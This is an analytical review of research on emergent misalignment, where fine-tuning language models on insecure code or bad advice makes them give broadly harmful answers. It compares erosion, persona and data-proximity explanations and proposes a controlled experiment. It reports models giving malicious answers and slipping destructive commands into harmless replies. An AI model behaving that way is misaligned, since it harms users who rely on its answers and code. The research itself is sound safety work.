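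The standard demonstration of emergent misalignment uses code. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for programming help, each paired with an answer that contained a security vulnerability with no comment about it. Afterwards, the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time.

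The fine-tuned GPT-4o also gave harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. The researchers used eight open questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. A judge model scored each answer for harm and coherence, and the researchers discarded the incoherent ones. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original model. The rate was about 50% for a fine-tuned version of the newer GPT-4.1.

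Fine-tuning on secure code didn't have this effect, and neither did fine-tuning on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class. The answers were identical with and without the request, so the insecure code alone can't be the cause. Betley and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on the intent the examples imply, since slipping a vulnerability into someone's program looks malicious unless they asked for it.

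The models trained on insecure code still refused most explicitly harmful requests. Models trained to comply with such requests did not become broadly misaligned. Refusal tests alone could therefore miss emergent misalignment.

### A base model that answers everything with code

To test whether the effect depends on post-training, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned the base model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct on the secure and insecure code. The fine-tuned base model answered every question, including the one about ruling the world, with code.

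This is probably because the base model had not been trained as a chat assistant, so the 6,000 coding tasks were its only training in answering a user, and every answer was code. The Instruct version had already been trained on conversations about many subjects, and it still answered ordinary questions in prose after fine-tuning on the same tasks.

The researchers put each question inside a request about an application built with Flask, a Python tool for making websites. The model could still write code that included an answer in ordinary words.

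The models trained on insecure code often put vulnerabilities in otherwise harmless answers. One might list good deeds it would do as ruler of the world and include a command that deletes all the files on a computer. The training taught this behavior directly, so it shouldn't count as emergent. The researchers therefore raised the minimum coherence score from 50 to 95 out of 100, then checked by hand that the remaining misaligned answers usually contained something harmful besides insecure code.

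In this setting, the base models trained on insecure code were misaligned much more often than those trained on secure code, and more often than the Instruct models trained on the same insecure code. The paper charts these rates separately for each question and gives no overall percentages.

Betley and colleagues advise caution about the absolute numbers, because insecure code and emergent misalignment can be hard to distinguish. For example, code that makes a web page display "join my cult" is arguably both. They also say more work is needed to tell whether the difference between base and Instruct holds for other models and contexts.

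The web application is another reason for caution, because it raised the Instruct models' rate compared with the plain questions. The base models have no equivalent figure because they couldn't answer the plain questions in prose. Perhaps the coding context just brings out more of the training's effect in a base model. The evidence that a base model can become misaligned in this way rests on the secure-code control, and it is much stronger than the evidence that a base model is more susceptible than an Instruct model.

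### Bad advice, other families and a failed replication

Fine-tuning on data without code can also cause misalignment. Turner and colleagues made three datasets in which an assistant gives bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. Betley and colleagues report that these datasets produced misalignment rates of up to 40%, and that the effect appeared in Qwen, Llama and Gemma chat models from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Larger models were misaligned more often, except in the Gemma family, which was also harder to misalign in general.

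Most of these datasets are at least partly synthetic, but *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) used real answers to chemistry questions from a public question-and-answer site. Fine-tuning on the most downvoted answers caused broad misalignment. Fine-tuning on the most upvoted answers to the same questions also caused it, though to a lesser degree, so some of the apparent effect of bad data may come from narrow fine-tuning in general.

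In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) report figures that help separate the two. They fine-tuned four models on the secure and insecure code and scored answers to the eight questions from 0 to 100, where higher means better aligned.

| Model | Before | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
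| Qwen3-235B | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

Fine-tuning on insecure code lowered every model's score by at least 25 points. Fine-tuning on secure code did not lower the GPT models' scores, but it lowered Qwen3's by 11 points, about a third of the 32 points it lost with insecure code. Without the secure-code control, Qwen3's entire 32-point drop would have seemed to come from the vulnerabilities.

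The effect doesn't always appear. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct on code vulnerabilities, but its model gave no misaligned answers to the original questions. According to the model's download page, this was "for reasons we don't currently understand".

Chance could explain this, because the effect is small in this model. Fewer than one in ten of its answers to the plain questions were misaligned in Betley and colleagues' own runs. If the true rate were 5%, a sample of 50 answers would contain no misaligned ones about 8% of the time. Different training settings could also explain it, but the page doesn't give the settings or the number of answers.

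One failure doesn't cast much doubt on emergent misalignment in general, given the results from other models. It is more of a problem for the comparison of base and Instruct versions, which used the same Instruct model.

### Does fine-tuning erode earlier alignment?

Giordani (2025) argued in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* that post-training suppresses harmful behaviour the base model already had, and that narrow fine-tuning wears away this suppression rather than creating new behaviour. The argument is based on a comparison of the Qwen2.5-Coder base model, its Instruct version and an Instruct version fine-tuned on insecure code.

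The Instruct model gave a low probability to a harmful answer in which an AI wishes it could kill dangerous people. The base and fine-tuned models gave that answer much higher and very similar probabilities, as if the fine-tuned model had gone back to being a base model.

He then looked at the models' activations. For each layer $l$, he averaged the activations of the base and Instruct models on insecure code and subtracted:

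$$v_l=\mu_l^{\text{Instruct}}-\mu_l^{\text{base}}.$$

Along this "alignment direction", the fine-tuned model resembled the Instruct model in the early layers and moved towards the base model in the later ones.

This is suggestive, but the direction, like the weight difference in SafeLoRA, contains everything that post-training changed. A model trained to reply only with code might move back along it without becoming less safe. Testing a model fine-tuned on secure code could have settled this, but Giordani didn't do so.

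He also found that insecure code pushes the weights in different, sometimes opposite, directions depending on whether the user asked for it. That fits the models' behaviour, but the opposition may be partly a result of his method. He subtracted the mean before comparing the examples. If that was the mean of the requested and unrequested examples together, the two groups would fall on opposite sides of it on average, whatever they contained.

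The base-model result is the main evidence against erosion as a full explanation. The base version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B had no post-training to erode, yet it became misaligned after fine-tuning on insecure code, though not on secure code. Betley and colleagues also cite an OpenAI study in which a version of o3-mini without safety training became more misaligned than versions with it. If erosion fully explained the effect, the versions with safety training should have become more misaligned. Still, Qwen's base models refuse some harmful requests, so even the base model may have had some safety behavior to erode.

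Zhang and colleagues compared seven misaligned, fine-tuned models with the corresponding pretrained models on each of 320 questions from a harmfulness benchmark. If fine-tuning merely restored the pretrained model, the two should get similar scores. The scores differed significantly for all seven pairs. Their correlation averaged about 0.3, so the pretrained model's scores explained only about 9% of the variation in the fine-tuned model's.

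This test isn't decisive either, because the pretrained models had not learned to follow instructions and received the questions in a different format. Zhang and colleagues suggest a fairer comparison, using a base model taught to follow instructions without any safety data.

Erosion may well contribute in chat models, but it can't explain why a base model becomes misaligned after training on one kind of code and not the other.

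### Does the model take on a different character?

According to the rival explanation, a model learns during pretraining to imitate many kinds of people and fictional characters, and post-training then makes it answer as one of them, a helpful assistant. Someone who secretly puts vulnerabilities in other people's code is more likely to be malicious than helpful, so training on such code shifts the model towards malicious characters, who also give bad advice about marriage and medicine.

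This would explain why it matters whether the user asked for the insecure code, and why a base model is affected, since it learned the characters in pretraining. Costa and Vicente also describe evidence from inside a model, where OpenAI researchers found a "toxic persona" feature that is active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Emergent misalignment increased when the researchers strengthened this feature and decreased when they suppressed it.

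Costa and Vicente think that fine-tuning does more than change the assistant's character. They asked models to answer 30 questions about morality on a scale from 0 to 5, as each of 100 different people, ten times each. Before fine-tuning, 19% of GPT-4o's answers were 0 or 5. This rose to 73% after fine-tuning on insecure code and 48% after fine-tuning on secure code. Every character's answers had become more extreme, but if fine-tuning had only replaced the assistant with a villain, the model's other characters should not have changed.

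The models also became less consistent when they answered the same question repeatedly as the same person. By the researchers' measure, consistency fell by an average of 75% after fine-tuning on insecure code and by 60% after fine-tuning on secure code. Much of the drop evidently comes from narrow fine-tuning of any sort.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea of a general evil character. They argue that harmful behaviour spreads from the training data to similar prompts, as anything else a model learns would. They averaged the starting model's activations on the training prompts to get a centre, $\mu$. The distance of a new prompt with activation $a$ is then

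$$1-\cos(a,\mu).$$

Across 12 combinations of a dataset with a Qwen, Gemma or Olmo model, the fine-tuned models gave more harmful answers to prompts closer to the centre. The average rank correlation was −0.73, where −1 would be a perfect relationship. This probably overstates the relationship a little, because the researchers grouped the prompts before computing the correlation and reported the layer that worked best. All the models were instruct versions before fine-tuning.

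The format of the training data also mattered. Examples written as code produced about half as much misalignment as examples with the same content written as conversations. This may help explain why bad medical advice has a stronger effect than insecure code, since the test questions look like requests for advice. Similarly, Betley and colleagues found more misalignment when the test questions resembled the training data.

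Li and colleagues also looked for a shared "misalignment direction", which they extracted in much the same way as a refusal direction. In Olmo, the directions from bad medical and bad financial advice were similar (a cosine of 0.77), but those from medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the medical model's own direction cut its misalignment rate from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code direction from the same model raised the rate to 15.3%.

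For comparison, they used a system prompt to tell the original models to be evil. On average, harmful answers then had almost no relationship with distance (−0.08, versus −0.75 for the fine-tuned models). They conclude that fine-tuning doesn't give a model a general evil persona.

The results varied widely between models, though. For Olmo, the correlation was −0.66 with the evil prompt and −0.65 after fine-tuning, so this test did not distinguish the two. Most of the difference in the average came from Gemma, whose correlation was +0.69 with the prompt and −0.84 after fine-tuning.

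These results are good evidence against a complete switch of character that affects every prompt equally. They are weaker evidence against the character explanation itself, because a model might take on a malicious character mainly when the prompt resembles its training examples. Distance from those examples predicts where harmful answers will appear, but it doesn't explain why training on bad medical advice should lead to any harmful answers outside medicine. Both accounts could be partly right.

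### A matched experiment across all three versions

To separate these explanations, researchers would need base, instruction-tuned and chat-aligned versions of a model that differ as little as possible apart from those training stages. Released versions rarely meet this condition, because most developers mix refusals into their instruction data. Researchers would therefore have to make the last two versions themselves. They could train a copy of a base model on ordinary instructions without refusals, then train a copy of the result to decline harmful requests.

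Bad medical advice would be a better test corpus than insecure code. A base model fine-tuned on advice should answer questions in prose, so the web application wouldn't be needed. Each version should also get a control run on good advice in response to the same questions. If $m$ is the rate of misaligned answers, then for each version

$$\text{effect of fine-tuning in general}=m_{\text{good}}-m_{\text{before}},$$

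$$\text{effect of the bad advice}=m_{\text{bad}}-m_{\text{good}}.$$

The explanations make different predictions about the second quantity.

| Explanation | Predicted effect of the bad advice |
|---|---|
| Erosion | Large in the chat-aligned version, small in the base version |
| Change of character | Clear in all three, perhaps smaller where post-training has fixed the assistant's character more firmly |
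| Closeness to the data | Present in all three, and concentrated on prompts similar to the training data |

Adding the same bad advice in the form of code would test the last explanation further.

The versions may learn at different speeds, which could make a comparison after a fixed number of training steps misleading. In most of Zhang and colleagues' runs, misalignment grew as the loss on the training data fell. A base model that fitted the bad advice faster would therefore look more susceptible even if it wasn't. The researchers should save checkpoints and compare the versions at the same training loss, with several random seeds for each.

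Tests of models fine-tuned on a small extremist or flawed corpus should ask the questions both in plain text and in a chat template, and should use hundreds of questions instead of eight. They should also report more than one overall rate. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) shows that models with the same rate on the original eight questions can misbehave in different ways. It introduces a benchmark that measures eight kinds of misaligned behaviour separately, uses matched harmless controls, and filters out answers that merely repeat the subject of the training data. Tests should also count refusals and incoherent answers separately.

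The same design would work for political views and wouldn't require extremist writing. The Wikipedia and Grokipedia corpora already cover the same subjects with different slants. Researchers could fine-tune all three versions of the model on each corpus and measure each version's political position before and after.
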